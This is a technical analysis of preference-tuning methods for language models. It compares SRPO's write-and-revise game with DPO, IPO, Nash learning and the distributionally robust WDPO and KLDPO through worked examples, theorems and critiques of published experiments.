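Choi and colleagues state their theorem for any α from 0 to 1. The solution of the game minimises the loss for every such α, but when α is 0 or 1, other policies minimise it equally well.

At α = 1, the writer does not appear in the loss. It can change only because it shares a network with the reviser. That sharing may explain why α = 1 performed almost as well as the best setting in the paper's tests.

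At α = 0 the problem is less obvious. The joint loss involves v(y′|y) and v(y|y′) but not v(y|y), the reviser's probability of leaving a draft unchanged. For any writer that gives every response some probability, a reviser can satisfy the equation by adjusting the ratio between its small probabilities of changing y into y′ and y′ into y, while leaving the draft unchanged the rest of the time. The joint loss is then zero for any such writer.

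If α is strictly between 0 and 1 and every response is represented in the data, the reviser loss uniquely determines the reviser, and the joint loss then uniquely determines the writer. The solution of the game is therefore the only minimiser.

### Three responses and two ways of sampling them

Choi and colleagues illustrate the independence from μ with an example that has no prompt and three possible responses. People prefer y₂ to y₀ 70% of the time and y₂ to y₁ 75% of the time, so y₂ beats both alternatives. They prefer y₀ to y₁ 99% of the time.

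One dataset of 10,000 pairs comes from a uniform behaviour policy. The other comes from a behaviour policy that produces y₁ 70% of the time and each remaining response 15% of the time. All reference policies are uniform and β is 1.

The comparison includes DPO and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed. IPO drops the Bradley-Terry model and directly maximises the chance of beating a response from μ, with the usual KL penalty. Its solution is:

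π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( average of p(y beats y′ | x) over y′ from μ, divided by β )

The behaviour policy appears explicitly in this formula as the opponent. When opponents are sampled uniformly, the average win probabilities of y₀, y₁ and y₂ are 0.597, 0.253 and 0.650, counting a response's comparison with itself as 0.5. Under the skewed sample they are 0.813, 0.389 and 0.705, so the top response changes from y₂ to y₀. The preferences are the same in both cases, but under the skewed sample y₀ is compared with y₁ far more often, and it beats y₁ almost every time.

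With unlimited data, the exact solutions are:

| Method | Sampling | y₀ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | uniform | 0.362 | 0.257 | 0.382 |
| IPO | skewed | 0.392 | 0.256 | 0.352 |
| DPO | uniform | 0.405 | 0.069 | 0.526 |
| DPO | skewed | 0.632 | 0.063 | 0.306 |
| SRPO | either | 0.355 | 0.257 | 0.388 |

SRPO's figures in the last row are the reciprocals of Z, rescaled, where Z is 1.558 for y₀, 2.152 for y₁ and 1.428 for y₂. The calculation does not use μ. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained all three methods on the sampled data. Under skewed sampling, the most probable response became y₀ for DPO and IPO but remained y₂ for SRPO, with slightly different probabilities.

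The example can also be used to check the signs. For y₂ against y₀, the writer's log-ratios are 0.151 and 0.064, and the reviser's are 0.257 for changing y₀ into y₂ and −0.056 for the reverse. The derived formula gives the correct preference, 0.70, while the printed one gives 0.61.

Choi and colleagues set α to 0 for simplicity, which weakens the experiment as a demonstration because every writer can reach the minimum at that setting. The trained writer still favoured y₂, which must be partly due to the starting point and the optimiser. A value such as 0.5 would have tested the theorem more directly.

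### When DPO ignores the sampling too

The results in the table differ because the two methods have different numbers of free parameters. A single policy over three responses has two, because the probabilities sum to one, and it has to fit three comparisons. When it can't fit all three, minimising the loss gives a compromise weighted towards the comparisons that appear most often. SRPO has eight free parameters for the same three comparisons, two for the writer and two for the reviser's response to each of the three possible drafts. It can fit every comparison exactly, so their frequencies don't matter. The extra parameters also leave the writer undetermined at α = 0.

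In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) derived the compromise for a reward model trained under the Bradley-Terry assumption. The best-fitting reward reproduces each response's average win probability against the sampled opponents but may get individual match-ups wrong. They also proved that if the model gets even one match-up wrong, some other sampling distribution over the same responses leads to a different reward. DPO fits its implicit reward with the same loss, so these results also apply to DPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion without assuming Bradley-Terry, showing that DPO raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones.

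The three-response example violates the Bradley-Terry model badly. Under that model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. The odds of y₂ beating y₀ are 7 to 3, and the odds of y₀ beating y₁ are 99 to 1. The odds of y₂ beating y₁ should therefore be 231 to 1, but in the example they are 3 to 1.

If the preferences did follow Bradley-Terry, two numbers would be enough to fit all three comparisons, and DPO would reach the same optimum from any behaviour policy that produces every response. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about population optima, the solutions with unlimited data, and calls the invariance fragile because it depends on a strict assumption. So this theorem supports an advantage for SRPO over DPO only when Bradley-Terry cannot represent the preferences.

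Choi and colleagues give one formula for both IPO and DPO, which obscures the condition under which it applies to DPO. For DPO, the formula replaces the win probability in IPO's solution with its log-odds before averaging over the behaviour policy μ. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) points out that this matches DPO only under the Bradley-Terry assumption. Under that assumption, the log-odds are r(y) − r(y′), so averaging over μ subtracts the same constant from every response, and μ cancels. Without the assumption, the formula no longer describes DPO. For the three-response example with uniform sampling, it would put 63% of the probability on y₀, but Choi and colleagues' own DPO run favoured y₂.

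IPO's probabilities shift with the sampling even when Bradley-Terry holds, but Chen and colleagues prove that its ranking stays correct whenever preferences are strongly transitive. Strong transitivity means that the best of three responses beats the worst at least as often as it beats the middle one, and at least as often as the middle one beats the worst. Bradley-Terry preferences always have this property. In the example, y₀ beats y₁ 99% of the time but y₂ beats y₁ only 75% of the time, so the guarantee does not apply.

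Chen and colleagues also construct similar examples with consistent rankings of any length, in which a suitable choice of μ can push the best response to any place but last. But they prove that when one response beats all the others, some sampling distribution lets IPO rank it first. Developers who control how they sample responses could therefore change the sampling distribution instead of the objective, although they would need some idea of the preferences to choose the right one.

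It is an open question how often real preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model by enough to change which response ranks first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) cites evidence of preference cycles in both human judgements and labels from language models, and no reward score can represent such cycles. But a gap between odds of 231 and odds of 3 is extreme, and small departures from the model need not change the top response.

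Limited network capacity can also keep a language model from reaching the Bradley-Terry optimum, whatever the preferences are. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes that DPO's match between rewards and policies assumes the model can give any response any probability. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats this limitation as separate from the problem of preferences that no score difference can express. SRPO doesn't depend on score differences, but it still depends on network capacity. If its network can't satisfy all the equations at once, the size of the error in each equation depends on the frequencies of the pairs, and so the solution again depends on μ.

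### What the independence leaves exposed

The theorem requires a behaviour policy that gives every response some probability, but its statement omits this condition. Suppose there were a fourth response that μ never produced. The joint loss, like DPO's, contains only the difference between the writer's log-ratios for two compared responses. The writer could therefore move probability to the fourth response without changing the loss, as in the earlier toy case with an uncompared third answer. The KL penalties in the original game would limit this shift, but the regression loss that replaces the game does not.

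Limited data cause problems well before coverage fails. Under the skewed behaviour policy, only about 450 of the 10,000 pairs compare y₀ with y₂, against about 2,200 under uniform sampling. That comparison decides which response is best, so the most important estimate becomes the noisiest. This is an easy case, with three responses and thousands of judgements, whereas a prompt in a real preference dataset may have only one pair and one label. For everything else about that prompt, the network has to generalise from other prompts, and the responses in the training set influence how it does so.

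The reference policy also gains some of the influence that SRPO removes from μ. Z averages over the revisions the reviser's reference policy would propose, so an answer looks hard to improve if that policy rarely proposes anything better. Suppose the reviser's reference policy in the example produced y₁ 70% of the time and the others 15% each, while everything else stayed uniform. At β = 1, SRPO would then put 38% on y₀ and 36% on y₂, shifting the most likely answer to y₀, as the skewed data did in IPO. Developers at least know their reference policy and can choose it, which is often not true of the behaviour policy.

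A smaller β reduces this sensitivity, because β · log Z then approaches the win probability of the strongest challenger. That probability is 70% against y₀, 99% against y₁ and 50% against y₂, where no challenger does better than an identical copy. At β = 0.1, SRPO puts 87% on y₂ with a uniform reference for the reviser and 84% with the skewed one. With both references uniform, one round of revision lowers the share of y₂ from 87% to 82%, because the penalty keeps probability spread across answers, so the reviser sometimes replaces a good draft. So even an exact solution doesn't guarantee that revised answers are better on the whole.

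The most important point for the comparison with DPO is that the theorem varies only the source of the responses, while the prompt and people's preferences for it stay fixed. Choi and colleagues argue that dependence on μ is especially harmful on out-of-distribution tasks, where the desired behaviour may be far from anything μ produced. But the SRPO solution for a news article depends on people's preferences between summaries of that article, which a dataset of Reddit posts doesn't contain. SRPO's network has to extrapolate from the Reddit posts, just as DPO's does.

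The theorem does not cover preference shift either, for a similar reason. If people's judgements change, p changes, and so does the solution of the game. SRPO also has no ambiguity set. Its adversary improves individual answers and never chooses a worse data distribution, so no setting controls how large a shift from the training data SRPO protects against. Choi and colleagues tested SRPO on news articles after training on Reddit posts, but this theorem could not by itself explain a good result there.

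### How Nash learning differs

In Nash learning from human feedback, the rival policy receives only the prompt, not the answer it has to beat. Choi and colleagues point out that replacing the reviser with such a policy turns SRPO's objective into the Nash objective.

The small change has a large effect on how to solve the game. Because SRPO's reviser sees the draft, it has a separate problem for each draft, with a closed-form solution whose normalising terms cancel when two responses change places. In Nash learning, the best rival depends on the writer's whole distribution. With equal KL penalties, the equilibrium satisfies:

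π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( average of p(y beats y′ | x) over y′ from π, divided by β )

This is IPO's solution with the behaviour policy replaced by the trained policy. The opponents change as the policy changes, and a fixed set of responses can't represent them, so Munos and colleagues train online. At each step, their main algorithm, Nash-MD, samples one answer from the current policy and another from a blend of the current and initial policies. A learned preference model compares the two, and the result is the reward. Offline versions exist in theory, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions a 2024 analysis that covers both online and offline settings.

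The equilibrium doesn't depend on μ either. In the three-response example at β = 1, it gives the responses probabilities of 0.355, 0.258 and 0.387, almost exactly the same as SRPO. Nash learning adds a learned model of p, whose errors the policy may exploit. Choi and colleagues describe this model as a learned reward function, but it takes both responses together as input and so can represent preference cycles. Munos and colleagues argue that such a model is insensitive to the source of its training responses, but concede that this is exact only with perfect representations and unlimited data. SRPO needs much the same qualification.

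The two games can differ when preferences form a cycle. Pásztor and colleagues study a leader that answers and a follower that revises, with an objective that equals SRPO's when the two penalties have the same weight. They consider three groups of people who rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Suppose the groups make up 36%, 32% and 32% of the population, and there are no KL penalties. Nash learning gives A, B and C probabilities of 36%, 28% and 36%. The leader always answers A, which loses to its strongest challenger less often than B or C loses to theirs. If the first two groups exchange shares, the Nash probabilities become 36%, 36% and 28%, but the leader switches entirely to B. A KL penalty would make the switch less abrupt, but a writer trained against a reviser can still be more sensitive than a Nash policy to a small change in group shares.

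The reviser is more useful when a user can ask for another answer. With three equal groups, two independent Nash samples include a particular user's favourite answer 56% of the time, while an initial answer and one revision include it 67% of the time. A second revision raises this to 100%, because the reviser goes through every answer in the cycle, whereas three Nash samples include the favourite 70% of the time.

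Pásztor and colleagues trained their version online, using a learned preference model and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The leader's first answers tied with those of a Nash-trained model, with a win rate of 50.3%. The preference model favoured the follower's revisions over the leader's first answers 60.5% of the time, so the advantage over Nash learning came from the revisions.

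## How the write-and-revise method was tested against DPO

Choi and colleagues compared SRPO with DPO on summarisation and open-ended chat. In the best-known result, an SRPO model trained on Reddit posts summarised news articles, and a judge preferred its summaries to human ones 90% of the time, about 15 percentage points more often than it did DPO's. The SRPO model had revised each summary five times, and without revision its lead was 10.5 points. In the chat test, where the researchers tuned every method, SRPO's lead before revision was small enough to be due to chance.

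### From Reddit posts to news articles

Choi and colleagues started with LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 116,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, then trained separate versions with SRPO, DPO and IPO on 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

GPT-4 compared each version's summaries with the human-written ones for 1,024 Reddit posts and 1,024 news articles. The paper calls the news dataset XSum but links to XL-Sum, a related collection, so anyone repeating the test would need to check which one was used.

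| Number of revisions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRPO's lead over DPO on news (points) | 10.5 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 15.2 | 14.9 |

SRPO's win rate after five revisions was 90%, 15 points higher than DPO's. Because DPO's win rate did not improve with revision, this implies win rates of about 75% for DPO and about 85% for SRPO's first drafts. More than two thirds of SRPO's lead existed before any revision.

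With 1,024 articles, a win rate in this range has a standard error of a little over one point, far smaller than the 10.5-point lead. The total gain from five revisions, nearly five points, is also too large to be chance, but the gain from any single revision could be chance. The paper's error bands come from resampling the test articles, so they leave out variation between training runs, and the researchers report no repeated runs.

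On Reddit posts, SRPO scored best after four revisions, and its lead over the other methods was smaller than on news. Choi and colleagues expected the smaller lead because robustness should matter less on familiar material. SRPO's win rate was also higher on news than on Reddit, but the two rates are not comparable because they were measured against different sets of human summaries. DPO's 75% win rate on news is also not comparable with the 58% that Karouzos and colleagues measured on other news articles, with another model and judge.

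### What else could explain the lead on news

Choi and colleagues barely tuned the baselines in this test. For DPO they copied the settings of Rafailov and colleagues, with a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. For SRPO and IPO they used a β of 0.01 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. They picked IPO's settings from a range that worked and found that the exact choice made little difference, but they don't explain how they chose SRPO's.

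The β values are not directly comparable across the three losses, though a smaller β generally lets a model move further from its reference policy. Tang and colleagues addressed this by comparing methods at the same KL distance. Without that measurement, DPO may simply have learned less from the preference comparisons. IPO's result makes this more plausible, because IPO had the same settings as SRPO and no reviser, yet SRPO's lead on news was smaller over IPO than over DPO.

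In one of the published examples, the DPO and IPO summaries were probably matched with the wrong article. The article is about a petition over graves in Wales, which SRPO summarised correctly, but the DPO and IPO outputs both describe a court case about speeding points. Two separately trained models are unlikely to invent the same unrelated case. The mix-up doesn't affect the results if it is confined to the paper's appendix, but if it was also in the files that GPT-4 judged, the baselines' scores are too low. A few such errors would not account for the whole 10.5 points, because about one article in eight would have to be wrong.

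Length could also affect the scores, since language models acting as judges often favour longer answers. In the three published examples, SRPO's revised summaries have 36 to 40 words and the human ones have 19 to 21. In the two examples where DPO had the right article, its summaries have 35 and 37 words. Length may therefore have raised every method's win rate against the human summaries while having little effect on the gap between SRPO and DPO. Three examples are too few to confirm this, and the researchers report no average lengths.

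Even if SRPO's lead is entirely real, the experiment does not test the theorem that SRPO's solution is independent of μ, because every method was trained on the same Reddit comparisons. A direct test would train each method on two datasets with the same prompts but responses from different sources, then measure how much the resulting models differ. Choi and colleagues ran such a test only in their three-response example, never with a language model.

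### Chat prompts, with tuned baselines

The second test used a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a better design. Choi and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on 53,000 chatbot conversations, then trained it for one pass on 64,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. They searched over β and the learning rate for every method. To reduce the effect of length on training, they averaged log-probabilities over the tokens of a response instead of summing them. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, already does this, so they changed only the other methods.

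The other new baseline was Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), whose loss is the DPO loss plus an imitation loss on the preferred responses. It is also a min-max method, with a worst-case reward model as the adversary.

GPT-4o judged the models' answers to Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred SRPO's answer in direct comparisons. In the last column, both models had revised their answers once.

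| Opponent | No revision | One revision each |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.67% | 67.50% |
| IPO | 51.10% | 57.50% |
| RPO | 51.30% | 58.30% |
| SimPO | 63.1% | 74.90% |

If two methods were equally good, their win rate over 500 prompts would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a result must be about 4.4 points away from 50% to meet the usual 95% standard. Without revision, only SRPO's win over SimPO meets it. SRPO's lead over DPO is 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real difference, and its results against IPO and RPO are effectively ties. After one revision, all four leads meet the standard.

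The comparisons after revision need care, however, because a method's lead can grow when the other method gets worse. Choi and colleagues also compared every model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version. Against that model, SRPO's win rate was 4 points higher than DPO's and IPO's without revision, and 6 points higher after one revision, when SRPO won 56% of comparisons. If both leads are over DPO's and IPO's first answers, revision raised SRPO's win rate by only about 2 points. Yet its win rate in direct comparisons with DPO rose by 14 points, most likely because revision made DPO's answers considerably worse.

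A developer using DPO would keep the first answer, so the most useful direct comparison would be SRPO's revised answers against DPO's unrevised ones. The paper doesn't include that comparison. The nearest substitute is the 6-point lead over the baselines, but with 500 prompts that lead is slightly less than two standard errors, unless the two methods' results on the same prompts are strongly correlated.

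Further revisions lowered SRPO's win rate on Arena-Hard, but on news articles the win rate kept rising until the fifth revision. Developers would therefore have to find the right number of revisions for each kind of task, which is difficult if they don't know what users will ask.

Arena-Hard is also a weak test of distribution shift because its prompts are general-purpose, like UltraFeedback's. Choi and colleagues report no scores on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, so readers cannot tell how much each method's performance fell when the prompts changed.

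The tie with RPO is weak evidence about imitation losses, because the version of RPO tested was almost plain DPO. The search selected an imitation weight of 0.00001, which the loss multiplies by a β of 10. If both parts of the loss average over tokens, the preference part's initial effect on the preferred response is about 50,000 times as strong as the imitation part's. The difference between SRPO's results against the two methods, 51.30% and 53.67%, is well within the sampling error.

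### Extra attempts at inference

Five revisions require six generations in sequence, each with a longer prompt than plain DPO needs. A matching baseline would also give DPO six attempts, but it would need a way to choose the best one, such as a reward model, whereas SRPO keeps its last revision. Not needing to choose is convenient, but it is separate from the claim that SRPO trains a more robust model.

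Choi and colleagues gave the DPO and IPO models the same revision prompt as SRPO, although neither baseline had been trained to revise. In the caffeine-supplement example from Reddit, both models returned their drafts word for word, while SRPO added the product's name and its monthly cost. DPO's curve on news may therefore be flat partly because the model copied its drafts.

Pásztor and colleagues tested these points more thoroughly with their online method. Their small Qwen2.5 model, trained to revise, improved on its own first answers about 60% of the time. They also asked versions of the model without that training to revise their own answers.

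- The original model's revision beat its first answer 54.9% of the time.
- A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning made its answers worse, and its revisions won only 40.3% of the time.
- The Nash-trained model's revisions won 49.3% of the time, so revising made no real difference.

They also gave every method the same number of attempts and scored the best one from each set according to a simulated user's preferences. With one attempt, their method beat the original model in 73.8% of comparisons and the Nash-trained model did so in 72.6%. With two attempts, the figures were 77.3% and 71.8%, so a second attempt helps more when the model is trained to revise than when it samples independently. The reviser's score stayed level at three attempts and fell slightly at four and five.

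Revision can also do harm that a preference judge misses. Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with a DPO model that had the same starting point and prompts. They tested both on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare answers, and IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model followed explicit instructions.

| Model | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | IFEval |
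|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Revised answers | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |

Revised answers scored higher with the judge but followed fewer instructions. Even before training, the starting model's IFEval score fell from 67.5% to 59.9% when it revised its answers, so the revision prompt is probably part of the cause. Choi and colleagues used only preference judges, so they would not have detected such a drop.

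Adjusting for length also reverses the ranking, with DPO beating the revised answers on the unadjusted score but losing to them by 11 points on the adjusted one. The two models were trained on different feedback, which makes the comparison less reliable. The DPO model learned from the answers and judgements of stronger models, while the write-and-revise model learned online from a 70-billion-parameter judge. Still, the result shows how much the treatment of length can matter, and that correcting for it may favour the write-and-revise method. On Arena-Hard, the correction could either help or hurt SRPO. Averaging log-probabilities during training doesn't correct the judge's preferences during testing.

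### How much the adversary contributes

Choi and colleagues repeated the summarisation test with α, the weight on the reviser loss, at 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

Training with only the reviser loss (α = 1) almost matched the best result, and mixing in the joint loss gave some further improvement, mainly on news articles. Training with only the joint loss (α = 0) did not reach top performance, which fits the earlier point that the joint loss alone does not determine the writer.

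At α = 1 the method is no longer min-max training in the intended sense. Written out for one pair, with d as the draft that the reviser sees, the reviser loss is:

( 1/2 − β · [ v(y⁺|d) − v(y⁻|d) ] )²

Apart from a constant factor, this is IPO's loss with a draft added to the prompt. The loss does not include the writer, which improves only because it shares a network with the reviser.

The near match suggests that most of SRPO's advantage in this test came from learning to revise, and that the adversarial training of the writer added less. This is uncertain because Choi and colleagues describe the best overall scores, which come after revision, and the writer's adversarial training might matter more for first drafts. Even at the weakest setting, SRPO's win rate on news stayed above roughly 80%, compared with about 75% for DPO, so part of the lead doesn't depend on the balance between the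 two losses.

*PLM* (2025), a technical report on a language model designed together with its hardware, also found a benefit from training a model to revise. It used a different refinement loss because earlier open models often got worse over several rounds of revision. *PLM* reports that the loss also improved the model's direct answers, but gives no figures for that effect.

The experiments by Pásztor and colleagues also suggest that the reviser is useful without the writer trained against it. It improved answers from the Nash-trained model 60.0% of the time, almost the same rate as for its own writer's answers. Without revision, the writer tied with the Nash-trained model at 0.5 billion parameters but won only 37.7% of comparisons at 1.5 billion and 36.2% at 3 billion. Revision raised these win rates to 51.1% and 49.3%, roughly a tie. The researchers think a different balance between the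 two roles would help the 1.5-billion-parameter model and longer training would help the 3-billion-parameter one.

A simple experiment would separate the two effects in SRPO. It would train a writer with well-tuned DPO, train a reviser separately with the reviser loss, and have the reviser revise the DPO model's answers. If this combination matched SRPO on news articles, the min-max objective would have added nothing there.

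### Later use at Cohere

Cohere later used SRPO to train a commercial model with 111 billion parameters. *Command A* (2025), the company's technical report on the model, compares SRPO with DPO, IPO and an older method, SLiC, for teaching the model to follow instructions. SRPO performed best across the evaluation tasks, and Cohere built its specialised models from an SRPO-trained checkpoint. It used SRPO again in the final stage of training, alternating with online reinforcement learning.

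This shows that the method works at a much larger scale than 8 billion parameters and that a company with a choice of methods preferred it. But the report contains no scores for the comparison, so the size of the advantage is unknown. It also includes an untested claim that SRPO generalises better in varied deployments because its solution doesn't depend on μ. The final model's benchmark results don't isolate SRPO's effect, since they also reflect the merging of several specialised models and the online training. For the model specialised in safety, Cohere used IPO rather than SRPO, and found that IPO and DPO performed about equally well.

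No independent group appears to have published a reproduction of the news result by late 2026. Choi and colleagues said the next step was to test on a wider range of tasks, because they expected SRPO to hold up better than methods that specialise in the tasks most common in their data. The comparison at Cohere came closest to such a test, but without published scores it can't confirm that prediction.

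## Training against the worst nearby data distribution

Unlike SRPO, the two methods from Xu and colleagues let the user set how far the data may shift, measured by Wasserstein distance in WDPO and by KL divergence in KLDPO. Both beat DPO on most of the reported tests. But the approximations that make them practical leave the adversary much weaker than in the theory, and under ideal conditions KLDPO gives the same policy as DPO with a larger β. The experiments don't show that either method does better than simply raising β in DPO.

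### What the adversary may change

The ambiguity set surrounds the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels, so the adversary can use the whole KL limit to shift one of these or divide it among them. The total KL divergence is the divergence of the prompts, plus the average divergence of the responses given the prompts, plus the average divergence of the labels given both. In the earlier example, changing a mix of 80% coding and 20% medical questions to an even mix produced a divergence of 0.22. The adversary could produce the same divergence by leaving the prompts alone and reversing people's preferences on about an eighth of the pairs, if 90% of people had agreed on each pair.

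Xu and colleagues explain that alternating gradient steps between the model and the adversary, which work for many min-max problems, don't work here because the adversary is a distribution over texts and has no parameters to adjust. Developers also have samples only from the training distribution. WDPO and KLDPO therefore replace the adversary's problem with a formula that uses only the existing data.

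### WDPO penalises sensitivity

An adversary with a small Wasserstein allowance does best by moving records a short way in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The damage is roughly the distance moved times the steepness of the loss, so the worst-case loss is close to the ordinary loss plus a penalty on steepness:

WDPO loss ≈ average of ℓ(z) + ρ₀ · √( average of ‖∇ℓ(z)‖² )

Here ℓ(z) is the DPO loss on record z, ∇ℓ(z) is its gradient with respect to the record rather than the model's parameters, and ρ₀ sets the strength of the penalty. The theorem behind the formula assumes a radius that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of records. The formula therefore suits sampling error, which also shrinks with more data, better than a lasting change in the users.

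A language model receives text as whole-number tokens, so the gradient cannot be taken with respect to the text itself. Xu and colleagues take it with respect to the embeddings, the vectors into which the model converts the tokens. The penalty then discourages the margin from changing quickly when the embeddings change slightly. Such changes may not correspond to any real change of wording. They also leave the label unchanged, so the practical version of WDPO does not train against changes in people's judgements, although Xu and colleagues set out to solve preference shift.

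In large-scale training, each processor handles only a few records at a time, so the square root of their average squared gradient norm is very noisy. Xu and colleagues therefore drop the root and add ρ₀ · ‖∇ℓ(z)‖² to the loss of each record. They justify this by noting that √x ≤ x when x ≥ 1. When the squared norm is below 1, the new penalty is weaker than the one it replaces, and the method does not prevent this. WDPO also has to compute two gradients at every step, one for the penalty and one for the update, and the researchers left it out of their largest experiment because of this extra computation.

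### KLDPO reweights the records

With a KL allowance, the adversary's best move has an exact form. It multiplies the weight of each record by an exponential function of its loss:

weight of record i is proportional to exp( ℓᵢ / τ )

The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights favour high losses. The table shows the weights for three records.

| Loss | DPO | KLDPO, τ = 1 | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 |
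|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

At τ = 1, the average loss rises from 0.97 to 1.55, and the weights have a KL divergence of 0.28 from equal weights. In the exact theory, a developer picks the radius, which determines the temperature. KLDPO fixes the temperature instead, so the radius changes during training. At the start, when the model matches its reference policy, every record has a loss of 0.69, so the weights are equal and the radius is zero. The radius grows as the losses spread out.

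A KL adversary cannot give weight to a prompt missing from the dataset, because the formula only multiplies existing weights. KLDPO is more limited in practice, because it computes the weights within each training batch, which held 128 records in the Llama experiments. If a batch contains no medical questions, their weight stays at zero in that step.

Reversing a label is equally difficult. The adversary can change the share of labels favouring each response in a pair only if the data contain labels both ways, and a typical preference dataset has one label per pair. So here too, the network has to generalise from whichever other records gain weight.

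### A temperature of 0.005

Xu and colleagues used τ = 0.005 in some runs with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. At that temperature, the record in the table with a loss of 2.0 gets about 10¹¹³ times the weight of the next one, so training would in effect use only the worst record in each batch.

The actual losses were probably much closer together, because these runs used a β of 0.01, which keeps margins small. In the pair from the first section, the preferred response had gained 2 in log-probability and the rejected one had lost 3. With β = 0.01, that pair has a margin of 0.05 and a loss of 0.668. If its label were flipped, the loss would be 0.718. The two losses differ by only 0.05, but at τ = 0.005 the flipped record still gets about 22,000 times the weight of the original, so it would outweigh 127 records like the original combined. The weights are therefore close to even only at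 the very beginning of training.

The published description of the code leaves some doubt about the exact weights. Xu and colleagues subtract the average loss from each record's loss before taking the exponential, and they collect losses from all processors to make that average less noisy. If the code then rescales the weights to sum to one, as the formula requires, the average cancels and its noise has no effect. The average matters only if the code skips the rescaling, in which case τ also affects the overall size of each update.

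It also matters whether the weights are treated as constants when computing the gradient. They should be, since the adversary's choice is already fixed at that point, but the printed algorithm doesn't specify this. If the gradient also runs through the weights, the easiest of the three records gets a negative coefficient even at τ = 1, which pushes its loss up. Anyone reproducing the results should check both details.

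### When the worst case returns the ordinary answer

A more basic doubt comes from *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018), which studied classifiers trained against an adversary that reweights the training distribution within a limit, such as a bound on KL divergence. Hu, Niu and colleagues proved that if the loss simply counts errors, minimising the worst-case loss gives the same classifier as ordinary training. Each example has a loss of 0 or 1, so the adversary can raise the loss only by moving weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. With a total variation allowance of 0.1, error rates of 20% and 25% become 30% and 35%, so the better classifier remains better. They extended the conclusion to common smooth losses, including the logistic loss, for models flexible enough to fit any pattern.

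DPO is a classifier of this kind, since it predicts which of two responses a person prefers. For KLDPO, a short calculation shows what happens. Suppose a share p of people prefer the first response of a pair, and write s for the model's predicted share. The exponential of the logistic loss is a power of s, so with unlimited data KLDPO minimises, for each pair:

p · s^(−1/τ) + (1 − p) · (1 − s)^(−1/τ)

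Setting the derivative to zero gives:

log( s / (1 − s) ) = τ / (1 + τ) · log( p / (1 − p) )

If a share p of people prefer a response, DPO's best prediction is s = p, so its margin is log( p / (1 − p) ). KLDPO multiplies every margin by the same factor, τ/(1 + τ), so the two methods rank every pair in the same order. If 80% of people prefer a response, DPO predicts 80% and KLDPO at τ = 1 predicts 67%.

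Hu and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for the ranking, but a language model also generates answers, and the size of the margins affects how often it gives each one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, multiplying every margin by τ/(1 + τ) has the same effect as replacing β with β · (1 + 1/τ). With β = 0.01, a temperature τ of 0.005 corresponds to ordinary DPO with a β of about 2, which would keep the policy very close to its reference.

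The equivalence depends on a flexible model and unlimited data. A limited model may be unable to fit every pair, and the adversary then affects which pairs it fits poorly, as in the earlier choice between candidate A, which was good on coding questions, and candidate B, which was more even. With finite data and one label per pair, a large network can instead drive every loss towards zero, which leaves the adversary nothing to emphasise. Real training lies between these cases. The theorem does not apply to WDPO, because its adversary moves records instead of reweighting them.

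Still, given the calculation, a test of KLDPO needs DPO with a range of larger β values as a control. If DPO matched KLDPO at one of these values, developers could get the same benefit without an adversary. Hu and colleagues' remedy was to restrict the adversary to shifts with a known structure, such as changes in the proportions of groups.

### The price in data

Xu and colleagues prove that, as the dataset size n grows, both methods approach the policy that is best in the worst case. The error in the policy's parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO. By these bounds, halving the error takes 16 times as much data for the robust methods and 4 times as much for DPO.

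The slower rate comes from an indirect proof. For DPO, the gradient of the loss is a plain average over records, so its error and the error in the parameters both shrink as n^(−1/2). The gradient of a worst-case loss has no such simple form, so Xu and colleagues instead show that the error in the loss itself shrinks as n^(−1/2). Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error in the parameters, so the error in the parameters shrinks only as n^(−1/4).

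The result assumes that the policies are log-linear, which means that the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of known features, plus a constant for each prompt. It also assumes that the compared responses differ in every combination of features under every distribution in the ambiguity set. For example, if the adversary could put all its weight on pairs that are equally polite, the data would not show how much people value politeness. A larger radius makes this second assumption harder to satisfy. The assumption fails when there are two or more features and the adversary can put all its weight on a single record, which KLDPO's adversary can nearly do at very low temperatures.

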